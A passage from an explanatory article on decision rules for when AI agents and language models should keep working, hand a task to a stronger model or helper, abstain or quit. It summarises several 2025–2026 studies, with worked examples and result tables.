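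Waiting can also have value because it keeps a choice open. If the helper were about to leave, the agent should ask at once, since asking is worth 3 and working alone is worth 1.44. If the helper will stay, trying first is worth 3.32. The extra 0.32 is the *option value* of waiting, which comes from seeing whether a low-effort attempt works before asking for help.

The formula has no term for money already spent, so past spending matters only through what the agent learned from it and how it changed the remaining work. For example, two agents might each have spent 2 on this task, one on two failed steps and the other on a slow installation that revealed nothing about the task. The first should ask for help, because the chance that it can solve the task has fallen to 42%. The second should try, because its chance is still 60%.

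### Handing over in the middle of an answer

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the theory to a small language model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer. After each token, the system updates its estimate of the probability that the finished answer would be correct, using signals such as token probabilities. Shaikh calls this Bayesian self-escalation.

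A simple version compares handing over now with finishing alone. If a wrong answer costs *L*, calling the larger model costs *γ*, the larger model is right with probability *q*, and the small model still has *n* tokens to write at a cost of *κ* each, it should hand over when its belief is below

*q* − *γ*/*L* + *nκ*/*L*.

This is the previous section's threshold plus the cost of finishing the answer. It leaves out the option to hand over later, which the full recursion includes.

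The omission mattered in a simulation where the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The simple rule's first threshold was 83%, so it handed over most questions after a single token. It handed over 68% of questions in total and got 93.4% right. The full recursion handed over 40% and got 96.0% right, using less computation. Generating another token took very little computation compared with calling the larger model, so waiting for more evidence was usually better. But a constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, did almost as well, getting 95.8% right with the same amount of computation.

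Shaikh also tested a constant threshold, but not the full recursion, on real models. On 257 short Python tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 62.3% and a 7-billion-parameter one solved 80.9%. Handing a task to the larger model whenever the belief fell below 50% solved 74.7%, with 37% of the tasks handed over. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%.

The two models together wrote 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the system cut off many answers early. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding took 41% more tokens than the small model alone and solved about as many tasks. These figures count a token from the larger model the same as one from the smaller model, so they understate the computation the handovers required. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, whereas the simulation had assumed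 it was equally reliable on every question.

### Giving up in the middle of an answer

If no stronger model is available, a model can still stop and decline to answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues study this in *Knowing When to Quit: A Principled Framework for Dynamic Abstention in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a different paper from the Countdown study of the same name. They set the value of a correct answer at 1 and the value of declining at a fixed number between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. At every token, a small network reads the model's activations and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. The model stops when this estimate falls below the value of declining.

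Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule is at least as good as always answering or deciding before the first token whether to answer. It can still stop too soon. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and giving up 0.5. If the chance of a correct answer is 40%, the rule stops the model. But if the model's next paragraph would reveal that the chance was either 80% or zero, with equal probability, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The quantity that the rule maximizes also leaves out the computation saved by stopping early, because their formula doesn't count tokens.

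They tested the method on two small models with school-level and competition mathematics. The table shows results on the competition problems when each model gave up on 90% of them.

| Model | Correct when answering everything | Correct among the 10% answered | Best method with one fixed decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

Watching the whole attempt was clearly better than deciding at one point, but the high accuracy came with much lower coverage. Phi-3 kept only about 40% of the answers it would have got right, and Qwen kept about 21%.

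Like Chow's rule, the method treats the value of giving up as fixed, but Davidov and colleagues point out that a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

### When to end a sales call

The time spent on failed attempts is easier to measure in sales calls than in most other tasks. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025), Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecom company offered its mobile customers a new electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the salespeople's time.

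Staying on a call takes time that could go to the next one, which might end in a sale. Calls lasted 195 seconds on average and the chance of a sale was 0.055, so staying another 30 seconds gave up about 0.0085 expected sales (30/195 × 0.055). The researchers used this figure to work out, in hindsight, when each past call should have ended. They then trained GPT-4.1 to make those decisions from the transcript so far and set its thresholds by working backward from the last decision point.

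| Decision points | Call time saved | Original sales kept | Expected sales after reusing the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (salespeople only) | n/a | 132 | 132 |
| 60 and 90 seconds | 36% | 128 | 175 |
| 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 54% | 110 | 181 |

According to the paper's summary, the version that saved 54% preserved nearly all sales, but in the detailed results it lost 22 of 132. Adding the decision at 30 seconds lost 18 sales and was expected to bring in about 24 new ones. This makes sense only if the company has plenty of equally promising customers left to call. The new sales were also estimated from past averages rather than measured in a live trial.

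On another campaign six months later, the same models raised expected sales by only 10% with two decision points and 16% with three. On the original calls, GPT-4.1 classifiers that predicted failure, with thresholds chosen for accuracy, did worse than the model trained on stopping decisions, which was also built on GPT-4.1.

Salespeople seem to have waited for a clear refusal. The best predictor of whether they would end a call was the phrase "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which appeared in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that salespeople struggle to judge a call's prospects while conducting it.

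### Two runs with the same risk

An agent's chance of failure doesn't determine whether it should ask for help. Suppose two agents each have a 20% chance of success, success is worth $10, finishing costs $3 and asking costs $5. One agent lacks a password that a colleague knows, and getting help would raise its chance to 80%. The other has a damaged file, and a colleague would also have only a 20% chance of success.

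| Run | Continue | Ask | Quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing password | −1 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| Damaged file | −1 | −3 | 0 | Quit |

The *intervention advantage* is the expected value of intervening minus the expected value of continuing. It is 4 for the missing password and −2 for the damaged file. No threshold on the risk of failure gives the right decision in both cases, even if the estimate of that risk is perfect.

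In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in ALFWorld. They replayed each run to the same point several times and compared the results of letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among the runs with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting was best in 48%.

They then trained two monitors with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. Regret, the average value lost compared with the best choice, was 0.51 for the monitor that predicted failure and 0.09 for the other. Recalibrating a confidence score reduced its expected calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't reduce its regret.

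These tests used an ideal expert, while a live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the helper. In the live test, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while a controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention only had the same model check its answer. Like the repeated continuations described earlier, this training requires an environment that can return to an earlier point.

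*RESCUE* (2026) applies the same idea to robot alarms. Whether a robot can still recover depends on what has gone wrong, which intervention is available and how much time is left.

A small pilot can show whether an intervention helps on average. Vasudev and colleagues, whose condition for useful interventions appeared earlier, ran 50 ALFWorld tasks with a small Qwen model, which failed 89% of them. Intervening rescued about 12% of the model's failures but turned about 56% of its successes into failures, so the expected gain in success rate was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the intervention gained 2.8 points. Even when an intervention helps on average, it can make many individual runs worse.

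### What the agent has to know

The theory requires the value of a task and the costs of working on it to be measured in the same units. The sales study measured both as fractions of a sale. It is much harder to say how many tokens a bug fix or a literature review is worth, and the answer changes what the agent should do. If each step in the main example cost 2 instead of 1, an agent working alone shouldn't start. If success were worth 20 instead of 10, it should try six times before quitting.

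*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies when an agent should stop acquiring tools, sets an explicit exchange rate between tool cost and task value. Because such rates change, it helps to estimate the chance of success separately. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) does this for models that can stop reasoning early. Its method first learns to predict outcomes without using the token price, then fits the stopping decisions to a particular price. If the price changes, only the stopping decisions need to be refitted.

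Errors in the belief are harder to correct. Suppose the agent in the main example starts out 90% sure that it can solve the task, when the real chance is 60%.

| Starting belief | Alone: quits after | Alone: real value | With helper: asks after | With helper: real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 failures | 1.44 | 2 failures | 3.32 |
| 90% | 9 failures | 0.24 | 7 failures | 2.22 |

Working alone, the overconfident agent loses most of the task's value. With a helper available, it does worse than an agent that always asks immediately, which gets 3. The overconfident agent follows the rule perfectly and updates its belief correctly after each failure, but its initial estimate of success is too high.

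Overconfidence can make an agent quit sooner. If the agent correctly estimates a 60% chance that the task is solvable, but thinks each step on a solvable task has a 50% chance of success instead of 30%, it treats each failure as stronger evidence that the task is impossible. Working alone, it quits after three failures instead of four.

The worst case for self-escalation is a wrong answer that shows every sign of being right. Shaikh added such cases to the simulation until 30% of the questions that the small model would get wrong produced the same signals as correct answers. Overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the system handed over fewer questions, 37% instead of 47%.

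Shaikh also proves that when an agent makes a single choice between finishing and handing over, using the simple threshold above, its average loss from wrong beliefs is at most the cost of a wrong answer times the average error in the belief. If a wrong answer costs $100 and beliefs are off by 10 percentage points on average, the average loss is at most $10 per task.

Agents also don't always act on an accurate belief, as with the impossible engineering designs described earlier. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often judged a search result to be useless and then kept querying. Telling them the cost of a search or the rule for stopping wasn't enough to fix this. When told they had a limit of eight or 16 actions, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tended to answer when they reached it. When the researchers enforced the stopping rule from outside, the models answered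 after the same number of actions under both limits. With models this small, developers may do better to have the model only judge the evidence and a separate program decide when to stop.
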